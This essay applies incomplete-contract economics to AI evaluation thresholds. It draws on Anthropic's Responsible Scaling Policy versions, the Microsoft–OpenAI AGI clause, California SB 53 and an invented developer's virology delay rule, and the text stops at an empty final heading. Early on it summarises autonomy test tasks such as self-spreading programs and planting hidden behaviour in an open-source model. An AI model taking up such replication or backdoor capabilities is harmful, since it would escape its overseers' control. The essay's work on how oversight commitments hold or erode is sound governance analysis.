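# AI evaluation thresholds as contractual reference points: do they survive renegotiation after a capability surprise?

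## What evaluation thresholds promise and why agreements about AI are incomplete

An evaluation threshold is a written level of AI capability, judged by tests or by experts, that triggers an agreed consequence. Companies that build the most capable AI models began to publish such thresholds in 2023, usually in a safety framework, a developer's own policy linking capability levels to safeguards. At least one large commercial contract has also contained a threshold. People write these terms before the models exist and often rewrite them once the models arrive. Economists have studied whether the original terms of ordinary contracts still matter after such a change. Their answers may also apply to AI thresholds, though extending them from buyers and sellers to AI developers is an inference.

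Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one of the earliest thresholds. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a ladder of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic's own models were then at level 2. One way for a model to reach level 3 was to show early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. To measure this, the policy listed five sample tasks that would each take a competent specialist roughly two to eight hours, such as writing a program that spreads across poorly secured machines on a local network or planting a hidden behavior in an open-source language model. A model met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. It had ten tries at each, and one success counted as a pass because a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved until it succeeds far more often.

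The consequence of crossing the threshold depended on whether Anthropic had its level 3 containment measures ready. These were mainly security measures, strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they were not, it would pause training and analyze the risk. If the analysis put the model close to level 3, the pause would last until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed level 3, the company would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. From its first version onward, the policy also allowed Anthropic to respond to a crossed threshold by changing the threshold. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one, amend the policy and resume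 training.

Anthropic held nearly every role in this procedure. It chose the tasks, with advice from ARC Evals, an outside group that specialized in testing models for autonomy, and it ran the tests. Its board of directors approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that has a say in the company's governance. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the same document, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safely below a threshold. The consequence is triggered by a declaration that a threshold has been crossed, rather than by the capability itself, and either can occur without the other. A model may have an ability for months before a tester finds a way to bring it out. Anthropic may also treat a model that lacks the ability as having crossed the threshold, since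 under version 2.2 it does so whenever it cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below.

### Gaps, and who fills them

An incomplete contract is an agreement with no term for some of the situations that may arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side intends that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the promise has no term for either situation, even though it looks complete.

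Suppose the peas are merely late, and the farmer and the buyer agree to a Friday delivery for $180. This is renegotiation, a change of terms after signing that needs the consent of both parties. Now suppose the farmer has no contract, only a board at the farm gate promising fresh peas every Tuesday. The farmer can change "Tuesday" to "Friday" without asking customers, even if this annoys those who drove out on Tuesday. This is unilateral revision, a change that one party can make without the other's consent.

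Tirole (1999) thought almost every economist would agree that actual contracts are, or at least appear, quite incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons. The parties may fail to foresee an event, or foresee it and decide that a clause is not worth drafting. A court may be unable to verify the fact that a clause depends on. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to fill it then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this list to reward functions, the scoring rules that steer an AI system in training, rather than to agreements about developers' conduct, but it fits thresholds closely. Anthropic left level 4 and everything above it undefined in 2023 because it expected any early definition to become outdated, and it likened the scheme to "building the airplane while flying it". It called the five autonomy tasks placeholders. It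 also acknowledged that nobody could yet put a reliable upper bound on what a generative model can do. This is a problem of verification, because when a model fails a test, the model may be weak or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, much depends on who has the right to decide what happens, which economists call the residual control right. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, a revised version of his Nobel lecture, explains it with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two firms sign a long contract fixing the quantity, quality and price of the coal, but they cannot list every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, ash becomes a problem. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. The firms can renegotiate,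 but the mine can ask a high price for cleaner coal because the plant has no good alternative nearby. If the talks fail, the old contract still applies, and what each party would get under it is that party's threat point. The old contract can therefore affect the terms of the one that replaces it.

In a safety framework, the developer itself holds the residual control right. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy makes this explicit in a footnote. Where the wording is unintentionally ambiguous, the company acts on the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aims to clarify the wording in the next update.

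### Three kinds of document

Thresholds appear in contracts between firms, in policies that developers publish voluntarily, and in policies that a law requires developers to publish and follow. These differ mainly in who must agree before the wording can change.

Microsoft and OpenAI's contract included a capability threshold. Under the terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept certain exclusive rights until artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that this point had been reached. Six months later, the firms amended the agreement. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). This was a renegotiation in the strict sense, since both firms had to consent to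 the new terms.

Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on its own. Its public log lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and no outside party had to approve any of them. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise the RSP". He also granted that readers could easily get the impression of something more binding. Parts of the policy can also enter contracts. In 2023 Anthropic undertook to check its contracts with distribution partners for compatibility with the policy, and to include in them a mechanism binding those partners to the same or similar safety measures. A threshold from the policy may therefore become part of a contract that Anthropic can't change without the partner's agreement.

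California created the legal variety with Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. A developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and the duty concerns models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The developer chooses the thresholds and may change them, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Violations carry civil penalties, which give the framework some force until the developer changes it. Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary documents separate, and Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework as one of the places where it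 addresses such requirements. Amending the better-known voluntary policy therefore does not automatically amend the document that the law covers.

### Three kinds of surprise

A capability surprise is a capability that arrives earlier than planned, that tests cannot place clearly above or below a threshold, or that no threshold covers. Each creates a different problem for the written terms.

Developers train models in large steps and thorough tests take time, so a model can go well past a threshold between one test and the next. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a margin to allow for this. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power, and it aimed to set the test about sixfold below the level that really worried it. If both numbers held, a model that narrowly missed the threshold at one test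 could be at most four times further along at the next, still inside the margin. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on measuring the sixfold gap. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the gap, and it dropped the figure from the policy because, it said, the science of evaluation could not support such precise predictions. When a capability does arrive early, everyone may agree on what the text requires, but the safeguards are not ready, so the developer would have to stop in order to comply.

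Ambiguous results give the most power to whoever declares whether a condition holds, because nobody can say with confidence that it does or doesn't. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A threshold for AI research was also hard to judge. A model crosses it when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but noted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult"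 and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

Some dangers have no threshold at all. In version 2.2, Anthropic named cyber operations, the ability to automate or greatly enhance sophisticated destructive attacks on computer systems, as a capability that might need stronger safeguards. It set no threshold and no consequence for crossing one, only a program of testing and consultation with experts. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it had left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. A developer would have even less written guidance for a danger that nobody had anticipated.

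### What it means for a threshold to survive

"Survive" can mean that a threshold's text stays unchanged, that the developer takes the action the threshold prescribes, or that the old threshold still affects conduct and expectations after someone has changed it. A threshold can survive in any one of these senses but not in another.

The test of text is the easiest to apply, and also the easiest to pass without the result meaning much. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with others before it had amended the policy. It later said that the old wording was ambiguous about whether this also called for a policy update, and that the new tasks gave a stronger assessment of the same two-to-eight-hour benchmark. That may be right, but for a while the policy's text stayed the same even though the evaluation had changed.

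The autonomy threshold failed the test of text outright in October 2024, when Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would prompt further testing and faster preparation but would no longer trigger the level 3 safeguards automatically, because the company had concluded that abilities at that level did not need them. Version 2.2 still has a checkpoint for software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic still aims to have met, or nearly met, its level 3 security standard by the time a model reaches it. This is weak evidence that the old threshold influenced the later policy, since the company might have picked a similar marker if it had started from scratch.

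An invented case shows what stronger evidence would look like. A developer called Alder publishes a rule that if a model solves ten of twenty hard virology problems, Alder will delay its release for ninety days so that outside experts can examine it. A new model solves twelve. Alder's board raises the threshold to fifteen, which allows the company to release the model at once. But the safety staff have planned around ninety days, the experts have set aside the time, and a large customer asks what happened to the testing. Alder gives the experts forty-five days, which its policy no longer requires, and explains in its release notes why that is enough. Birch, a competitor, has an equally capable model and the same current policy but never had the lower threshold, and it releases within the week. Alder's old threshold fails on text, because the board replaced it, and on action, because the ninety-day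 delay never happened. It passes on influence, because the comparison with Birch shows that Alder allowed the forty-five days as a result of the old rule.

Real cases rarely offer a comparison like Birch, so anyone who wants to show that the old terms still had influence has to look for traces, such as a justification addressed to those terms or a safeguard that the new terms do not require. Theory gives some reason to expect such traces. In a model that Oliver Hart and John Moore published in 2008, a contract shapes what the parties feel entitled to and so acts as a reference point, the outcome against which a person judges whether they have been treated fairly. Hart describes later work with Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka on parties who write one contract after another, in which the first becomes the reference point for the second. If little has changed in between, this helps the parties agree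 to roughly the old terms. If a great deal has changed, their sense of what is fair may still come from the old contract, and they may fail to reach a new one even when both would gain from it. An old agreement can therefore help preserve a sensible safeguard or hinder a sensible revision.

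## Hart and Moore's case that a written term keeps its force

In the older theory of incomplete contracts, parties whose contract no longer suits them renegotiate to whatever arrangement creates the most value. The old terms affect how they divide the gain but not which arrangement they choose. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, argued that this theory leaves out resentment. People judge what they get against what the original contract allowed, and those who feel shortchanged cooperate less. A written term can therefore keep some of its force even when the parties are free to change it and have a reason to.

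### Letter, spirit and shading

In Hart and Moore's model, a buyer and a seller meet in a competitive market and sign a contract at date 0. They trade at date 1, when neither has a good alternative to the other. In their example of a wedding, the host can choose among many caterers and a caterer among many weddings six months ahead, but a week ahead neither can easily find a replacement. Between the two dates, both parties learn what the good is worth to the buyer and what it will cost the seller. A court can't verify these figures, so the parties can't write an enforceable contract in which the price depends on them.

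Courts can also enforce only part of what each side does. Hart and Moore distinguish perfunctory performance, which meets the letter of the contract, from consummate performance, which meets its spirit. A judge can establish whether the caterer served food, but not how good the cake was or whether the host was friendly to the staff. Consummate performance costs about the same as perfunctory performance, so in the model people provide it if they feel well treated. If they don't, they hold some of it back, which Hart and Moore call "shading". An aggrieved caterer may skimp on ingredients or refuse to discuss a last-minute worry, and an aggrieved host may quibble over details, pay late or give a bad reference.

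Each party to a contract feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits, and to nothing better. A party is aggrieved to the extent that the actual outcome falls short of that. If the contract permits only one outcome and that outcome occurs, nobody is aggrieved. If it permits several, the buyer and seller may feel entitled to different ones, partly because people exaggerate their own contribution to a joint venture.

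Let u<sub>B</sub> and u<sub>S</sub> be what the buyer and the seller get from the trade before any shading, and let a<sub>B</sub> and a<sub>S</sub> be their aggrievement in dollars. Each dollar of aggrievement hurts the person who feels it by θ dollars, where θ is above 0 and at most 1. The person can cancel the hurt by imposing an equal loss on the other side and, since shading costs nothing, does so in full. The buyer shades by θa<sub>B</sub> and the seller by θa<sub>S</sub>, which leaves them with net payoffs of

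U<sub>B</sub> = u<sub>B</sub> − θa<sub>S</sub> and U<sub>S</sub> = u<sub>S</sub> − θa<sub>B</sub>.

Together they destroy θ(a<sub>B</sub> + a<sub>S</sub>), and nobody receives what is lost.

### Why the parties fix a price early

Suppose a widget is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing, and both know this from the start. In the older theory they need no contract, because they can wait until date 1 and bargain over the 100. In Hart and Moore's model, waiting destroys part of that value. Any price from 0 to 100 is possible at date 1, so the buyer feels entitled to pay 0 and the seller to receive 100. If they settle on 60, the buyer is aggrieved by 60 and the seller by 40. With θ at 0.5, the buyer's shading destroys 30 and the seller's destroys 20. Every other price gives the same total, since θp + θ(100 − p) = 100θ. Bargaining can't remove this loss, because no court would enforce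 a promise not to shade, and if the buyer pays more to placate the seller, his aggrievement grows by as much as hers falls.

If the buyer and seller fix the price at date 0, at any level between 0 and 100, the whole loss disappears because each gets exactly what the contract allowed. The timing matters because the market at date 0 gives them a reasonably objective measure of what is fair. The seller accepts the market price because no other seller gets more, and the buyer accepts it because nobody will supply for less. Hart and Moore assume that by date 1 the parties no longer accept this measure unless they have written it into a contract.

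The parties need not fix every term. The price only divides the gains between the two sides, so leaving it open just creates a quarrel. Other terms affect how much there is to share and can be worth leaving open. An ordinary employment contract, for example, fixes the wage and lets the employer choose the task. In the model, this works well when the employer cares much more than the worker about which task it is. By analogy, an AI developer and its partner would gain most from fixing the consequences where their interests clash, such as a delay or the loss of a license, and could leave more discretion over the tests. The analogy is imperfect because the choice of test may decide whether the consequence follows.

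### The price of rigidity

A fixed price is harder to set when value and cost are uncertain. Hart and Moore give an example with three possible states of the world. They don't specify the probabilities, and the ones in the table are illustrative.

| | Low-value state | High-cost state | Normal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost to the seller | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

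Trade creates value in all three states, but no single price leads to trade in all of them. The buyer walks away in the low-value state if the price is above 9, and the seller walks away in the high-cost state if it is below 10. The parties could fix the price at 9 and give up the high-cost trade, for an expected surplus of 0.15 × 9 + 0.80 × 20 = 17.35. A fixed price of 10 does worse, at 16.50. Or they could agree on a range from 9 to 10 and settle the exact price later. They would then always trade, but in the normal state the buyer feels entitled to 9 and the seller to 10. Their aggrievement adds up to 1, and with θ at 0.5 they lose half a unit to shading. The range yields an expected surplus of 0.15 × 9 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.80 × 19.5 = 17.45, slightly more than a fixed price of 9 does.

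Renegotiation can reverse the ranking. Suppose the price is 9, the high-cost state occurs, and the parties write a new contract instead of abandoning the trade. The whole surplus of 10 is then in dispute, and they lose half of it to shading. They gain 5 instead of nothing in a state with probability 0.05, which adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 and raises the expected surplus under the fixed-price contract to 17.60.

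The general condition is simple. Let π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub> and π<sub>3</sub> be the probabilities of the low-value, high-cost and normal states. The renegotiated fixed price beats the range if

9π<sub>1</sub> + 10(1 − θ)π<sub>2</sub> + 20π<sub>3</sub> > 9π<sub>1</sub> + 10π<sub>2</sub> + (20 − θ)π<sub>3</sub>.

Most of the terms cancel, leaving θπ<sub>3</sub> > 10θπ<sub>2</sub>, or π<sub>3</sub> > 10π<sub>2</sub>. The strength of people's resentment drops out because it increases the losses under both contracts in the same proportion. The fixed price causes a quarrel over 10 units in the high-cost state, while the range causes a quarrel over 1 unit in the normal state, so the fixed price is better only if the high-cost state is less than a tenth as likely as the normal one. Here it is a sixteenth as likely. If the high-cost state had a probability of 0.10 and the normal state 0.75,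 the range would be better.

The factor of ten is specific to the numbers in this example, but the reasoning also applies to thresholds. If capability surprises are rare, a rigid threshold with an occasional painful renegotiation can work better than a vague one. It is doubtful that they are rare in AI, given how often Anthropic has revised its policy, although not every revision followed a surprise.

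### Three views of renegotiation

The figure of 17.60 is based on the assumption that the parties always renegotiate to the efficient outcome and lose something to shading in the process. Hart and Moore consider this assumption alongside two others and find it too optimistic.

On another view, reopening one term reopens all of them. Hart and Moore illustrate this with a musician who will play either Bach or Shostakovich for a host. Suppose the contract specifies Bach at a price of 12. On the night, Bach is worth 15 to the host and costs the musician 7 in effort, while Shostakovich is worth 20 and costs 10. Switching would raise the surplus from 8 to 10. If the parties argue only about how to share the extra 2, they lose 1 to shading (with θ at 0.5 again), and the switch is still worth making. But once the price is open to change, the musician may ask for as much as 20 and the host may offer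 as little as 10. They would then argue over the full 10 and lose 5, so they do better to stay with Bach, although both know that Shostakovich would be the better choice.

Hart and Moore prefer a stricter view, on which the parties change a price only if they can justify the change objectively, because exceptions are hard to limit. If the seller of the widget gets more than 9 when her costs are high, she will ask why the price can't also rise in the normal state. The parties might then as well have written the range of 9 to 10 from the start. Courts are also wary of renegotiation because one side may be exploiting the other, so they look for a reason that an outsider can check, such as an additional service that has raised the seller's costs. Hart and Moore think that social attitudes often follow the law. On this view, nobody renegotiates in the widget example, so parties who want flexibility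 have to write it into the original contract. The range is then the better contract, yielding 17.45 compared with 17.35 for the fixed price.

### A surprise at Alder

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has its ninety-day virology rule in a contract with a large customer, so it needs the customer's consent to change the rule. A model crosses the threshold a year earlier than anyone planned, and the delay will be very expensive for Alder.

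If renegotiation is efficient, the two firms cut the delay to whatever length now creates the most value, and Alder pays for the concession. But they resent each other over the size of the payment. The customer thinks it should equal everything Alder saves, while Alder thinks it should cover only what the customer loses. In response, the customer may become slower to report faults in the model. The old threshold no longer determines the delay, but the firms lose some cooperation by abandoning it.

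If changing one term reopens the whole contract, Alder can expect a request to shorten the delay to bring demands about fees and access to future models. Alder may therefore keep the ninety-day delay even though both firms would prefer forty-five days. When firms in this position do change a threshold, they are likely to change many unrelated terms too.

On the strict view, Alder can change the delay only by pointing to something an outsider could check. For example, it might show that the virology problems had leaked into the training data, so the score overstated the model's ability. Lost revenue would be a weak reason, because any delay costs revenue and Alder accepted that when it signed.

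In this example, a capability arrives early and everyone agrees that it has arrived. An ambiguous test result can cause aggrievement even without renegotiation. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) includes sample wording under which a developer takes containment measures if one of its systems is "plausibly capable" of a listed task and the developer can't yet demonstrate that the system is safe. A cautious reader and an impatient one could both cite the word "plausibly" in their favor. In Hart and Moore's terms, the clause permits two outcomes, and each side will feel entitled to the one it prefers.

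Hart and Moore discuss a similar difficulty with informal understandings. The buyer might tell the seller at date 0 that he will pay 9, and will raise the price to 10 only if her costs are high. Both will see her costs, so in principle she has no reason to resent a price of 9 when her costs are low. Hart and Moore accept this argument for nearly verifiable events, such as rain at a wedding, but think it fails for costs and values, because the seller can persuade herself that her efforts deserve the higher price and that a generous buyer would agree. The more objective the event, the easier it is to tie a term to it without causing aggrievement. A test with a fixed pass mark is more like the weather, while an expert judgment that a model is "close" to a threshold is more like the seller's view of her own efforts.

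When no threshold covers a danger, terms written for other dangers may still influence the parties. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2024) argue in *More is Less* that adding a clause for one event leaves less to argue about if that event occurs, but gives the parties an additional reference point if it doesn't, which can make agreement harder. Alder's customer might expect ninety days of testing for a model with dangerous hacking skills because it was promised ninety days for virology, even if a different safeguard would suit hacking better.

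### When everyone else gets something different

For most of their paper, Hart and Moore assume that the contract alone determines what people feel entitled to. They relax this assumption in a part they call "preliminary and speculative". Employees who accepted a fair wage often become unhappy when the employer later hires someone no better at a higher wage, because they compare themselves with the new colleague as well as with their own contract.

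To model this, Hart and Moore suppose that comparable deals elsewhere define a range of reasonable prices at date 1. An existing contract takes precedence as long as it isn't too far from that range. The seller feels entitled to more than the contract allows only if every outside price is higher, and the buyer feels entitled to pay less only if every outside price is lower. One example uses just the low-value and high-cost states from the table. With no outside comparisons, a contract with a range of 9 to 10 lets the parties trade at 9 in the low-value state and 10 in the high-cost state, and neither is aggrieved. But if the market price turns out to be 4.5 in the low-value state and 15 in the high-cost state, the buyer resents paying 9 when others pay 4.5, and the seller resents receiving 10 when others receive 15. They would have done better to sign no contract and trade at the market price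 at the time.

Whether to sign early therefore depends on how far the market is likely to move. Catering prices vary widely between weddings but change little in six months, so a host gains from fixing a price that far ahead. Over five years the whole market may shift, and a price fixed today could look unfair to one side by the wedding.

AI developers would most obviously compare themselves with their competitors. If other developers delay comparable models by 0 to 120 days, Alder's ninety days is within the range and remains the standard by which people judge Alder, even if one rival releases immediately. If no rival waits longer than thirty days, Alder's managers may start to feel that the old promise treats them unfairly, and the threshold stops working as a reference point even if nobody has amended it. A field where practice changes every few months resembles the example of the wedding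 in five years. This is a reason, besides the one Anthropic gives, for the company's decision to leave its higher safety levels undefined.

### Agreements that no court enforces

Most AI thresholds are in voluntary policies, so it matters whether Hart and Moore's model requires a binding contract. They think legal force is "perhaps of secondary importance", because the contract's role in their model is to settle expectations. Much of their analysis also covers an "agreement to agree", a framework for later negotiation that either side can leave if the talks fail. But they add that courts may still be needed to secure perfunctory performance, including payment, and that the solemnity of signing a binding contract may give weight to the expectations that come with it.

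This supports applying the model to a nonbinding understanding between two firms, but gives less support for applying it to a safety framework, because nobody bargains with the developer over the text and no competitive market sets the threshold. Read as a contract, version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy permitted both a pause in training and a new test. An outsider could feel entitled to the pause and an Anthropic researcher to the new test, and one of them would feel wronged even if the company followed its policy.

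### Normal and exceptional times

Hart and Moore's strict view leaves no room for a party that simply insists on better terms, but Hart (2009), in *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, does. Either side can threaten to stop cooperating unless the other agrees to a new price, which economists call hold-up. The victim treats this as a breach of the spirit of the contract. The two still trade, because both do better than by parting, but they now cooperate only in ways they can write into a contract, and lose part of the surplus.

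An invented example shows when a seller gains from holding up the buyer. The contract price is 15, the value to the buyer is 20 and the seller's cost is 10, so each side gains 5. Assume that hold-up destroys 40 percent of the surplus, that the parties split the rest equally, and that neither has any alternative. Hold-up would then give the seller half of 6, which is 3, so she keeps to the contract. If the value rises to 40, the contract still gives her 5 but gives the buyer 25. Hold-up would shrink the surplus from 30 to 18 and give each of them 9, so she threatens it and gains 4, while the buyer loses 16.

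With these numbers, the seller keeps to the contract until the value rises above about 26.7, and the buyer until it falls below about 17.1. Between those values both keep to the price, although each would like a better one, because hold-up would lose them the other's cooperation. If hold-up did no damage to the relationship, only one price in each state would be safe from renegotiation, and almost any change in value would lead to new bargaining.

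This suggests that a written threshold will survive moderate surprises but give way to large ones. Its strength would also depend on how much each party needs the other's goodwill. A cloud provider would find it harder to force new terms on a developer that has its own computing capacity. Hart also suggests that the parties can agree in advance to renegotiate if some outside index passes a set level, and that neither would then take the request as hostile. An evaluation threshold could serve as that index.

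Hart assumes that the victim of a hold-up is equally angry whatever the reason for it, though he concedes that this is debatable. A buyer may more readily forgive a seller who holds them up because costs have risen than one who does so because the buyer now stands to gain more. Similarly, people may forgive a developer that relaxes a threshold because a safeguard proved impossible to build, but resent one that relaxes it because sales are booming. Hart also responds to the suspicion that large companies don't have hurt feelings. He replies that people with big egos run them, and cites press reports that the renegotiated sale of a Home Depot business in 2007 caused considerable ill will. He accepts that the effects are probably different in companies that delegate many decisions. He expects the model to fit best where the contract is highly incomplete and a party can evade it in subtle ways,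 which describes many AI thresholds fairly well.

### Losses instead of grievances

An old term could also keep its force without resentment. In *Loss Aversion and Inefficient Renegotiation*, Herweg and Schmidt (2013) start from the finding that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In their model, the parties compare a proposed change with the original contract and feel losses of money separately from losses on the good itself.

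Suppose that losses count double and that a better version of the good would cost the seller 10 more to make. She feels the extra cost as a loss of 20, so she needs a price increase of 20. The buyer feels that increase as a loss of 40, so he will agree only if the better version is worth at least 40 more to him, four times the extra cost of making it. As a result, many changes that are worth more than they cost never happen.

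Herweg and Schmidt give an example where the ideal quantity rises one for one with a measure of demand. The original contract is for 1 unit, which is ideal when demand is 1. If losses count double for both parties, they keep the contract unchanged for any demand between 0.25 and 4. Beyond that range they renegotiate, but don't move all the way to the ideal quantity. By the same formula, at a demand of 8 they would trade 2 units instead of 8. If only one party is loss averse, the contract still stays unchanged for any demand between 0.5 and 2.

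For a threshold, this predicts no change after a modest surprise and too small a change after a large one. In Hart and Moore's model the damage is lost cooperation, whereas here it is that the new terms stay too close to the old ones. The two explanations may be hard to tell apart in practice, and neither is easy to distinguish from the view that an old contract matters only as a threat point. In Herweg and Schmidt's model the threat point and the reference point are the same. Herweg and Schmidt also note evidence that experienced traders, who hold goods in order to sell them, show less loss aversion. Corporate negotiators who see contractual rights as things to trade might therefore give them up more readily than the model implies.

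### How much the assumptions carry

Hart and Moore describe their assumptions about entitlement and shading as strong and "somewhat ad hoc". In 2008 they knew of no single model or experiment that supported those exact assumptions, and they called for experiments, which economists have since run. They also regard shading partly as a stand-in for other drawbacks of flexibility, such as haggling and lobbying. If so, a threshold could keep some force even in a company where nobody bears a grudge, because reopening it takes time and attention.

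Some of the model's assumptions can change without much effect, but others can't. If only the seller can shade, the basic model breaks down, because the parties can let the seller dictate the terms at date 1 and lose nothing. Hart and Moore suggest fixes, such as assuming that a buyer who can't retaliate still suffers from feeling aggrieved. The competitive market at date 0 also matters. Herweg and Schmidt cite laboratory experiments in which people shaded more under flexible contracts if competition had set the terms, but not if one party had dictated them. This makes the model harder to apply to safety frameworks, because the developer dictates their terms.

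Hart and Moore's case is also weaker if people feel entitled to what they realistically expect, instead of the best outcome the contract permits. Hart and Moore consider this possibility and say it changes little, since some shading remains. But in the widget example with three states, it greatly reduces the loss. If the contract allows a price from 9 to 10, a seller who expects the buyer to pay 10 only when her costs are high expects 9.05 on average. In the normal state she is aggrieved by 0.05 instead of 1, and the expected loss from shading falls from 0.40 to about 0.02. The case for a rigid price then largely disappears. In Herweg and Schmidt's model, parties who expect the renegotiated outcome in each state and take it as their reference point can reach the efficient result with no feeling of loss. Herweg and Schmidt reject this assumption because so much evidence shows that loss aversion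 affects behavior. But AI developers say openly that they will revise their thresholds, and people who believe them may feel entitled to much less than the current text offers.

Hart and Moore also assume that people care only about the outcome, not how the other side reached it, though they doubt this. A musician may accept Bach without resentment if the contract gave the host the right to choose. By the same reasoning, people who knew from the start that Anthropic could amend its policy may not mind when it does. Hart and Moore expect such tolerance to have limits, because the musician must also find the choice reasonable, and the host may have to work to persuade her.

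## The view that thresholds give way once they become costly

Hart and Moore had earlier helped build the older theory, in which resentment plays no part and the original contract matters only as a threat point in renegotiation. If that theory also describes AI agreements, a party may be paid to waive a threshold, but the threshold can't make a developer wait once waiting does the parties more harm than good.

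Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out this approach in 1986, in a paper on what firms gain and lose by owning assets. Hart and Moore extended it in 1988 to a buyer and a seller who can revise their contract after learning what the good is worth and what it costs. In both models, the only real effect of the original terms is on what the parties invest before they bargain. A party that expects to lose most of the gain from its investment has less reason to invest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on this work when they describe renegotiation. In their account, the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the second, and whoever wants the change must compensate the other side.

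### The same delay at two prices

Alder's contract with its large customer is again the example. A model has crossed the virology threshold, and Alder owes ninety days of outside testing. The table gives invented values, in millions of dollars, for three lengths of delay.

| Delay | Worth to the customer | Cost to Alder | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 days | 30 | 18 | 12 |
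| 90 days | 36 | 50 | −14 |

A delay of forty-five days is best for the two firms together. Under the contract as written, the customer would gain 36 and Alder would lose 50. Cutting the delay to forty-five days turns that joint loss of 14 into a joint gain of 12, an improvement of 26. To split the improvement equally, Alder pays the customer 19, which leaves the customer with 49 and Alder with −37, each 13 better off than under the old terms.

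If the contract had never contained a threshold and the talks failed, Alder would release the model at once and both firms would get nothing. They would still agree to wait forty-five days, because doing so creates a gain of 12, which they would split equally. This time the customer would pay Alder 24. The release is delayed by forty-five days with or without the threshold, so the threshold only makes the customer 43 million dollars richer and Alder 43 million poorer.

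The result is general. Let b(d) be what a delay of d days is worth to the customer and c(d) what it costs Alder. Let d<sub>0</sub> be the delay in the old contract and d<sub>1</sub> the delay with the largest joint gain. With an equal split, Alder's payment to the customer is

T = ½[b(d<sub>0</sub>) + c(d<sub>0</sub>)] − ½[b(d<sub>1</sub>) + c(d<sub>1</sub>)].

The old term d<sub>0</sub> affects the payment but has no influence on d<sub>1</sub>, which depends only on the difference between b and c.

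Competition can change d<sub>1</sub>. Suppose a rival releases a similar model, and the cost to Alder rises to 40 for a forty-five-day delay and to 100 for ninety days. Both delays now cost the firms more than they bring in, so the firms agree on immediate release and Alder pays the customer 68. The threshold has become very valuable to the customer, but it no longer leads to any testing.

These sums count only the two firms' gains and losses. With the rival in the market, a forty-five-day delay costs the firms a net 10. The delay is worth having if it would spare the public more than 10 in expected harm, but the public has no part in the negotiation and the firms will bargain the delay away. Any threshold that protects outsiders through a contract between two companies has this serious weakness.

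### A rule that nobody has to buy back

A threshold in a developer's own policy is weaker still. If Alder's board can amend the policy that contains its ninety-day rule, Alder can release the model at once without anyone else's consent. A customer who wants forty-five days of testing must then pay 24 for it, as it would if there were no rule, and a longer rule wouldn't change the bargain. Even under a law like California's, nobody outside Alder can veto the amendment.

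A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, made the same objection. The commenter argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can "simply change the commitment any time", and that what mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea. Karnofsky disputes much of the criticism, but he also does not believe that any leading AI company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If a company made the commitment only to look good, he expects it to abandon the commitment once it would clearly constrain the company.

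One episode fits that forecast well. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would require security strong enough to stop states from stealing its weights. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet that standard in the time available without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Another commenter recalls repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. This recollection came after the event, but the requirement did change. Security at that level is now only a recommendation for the whole industry, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organization GovAI explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

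### Can a cleverer contract hold?

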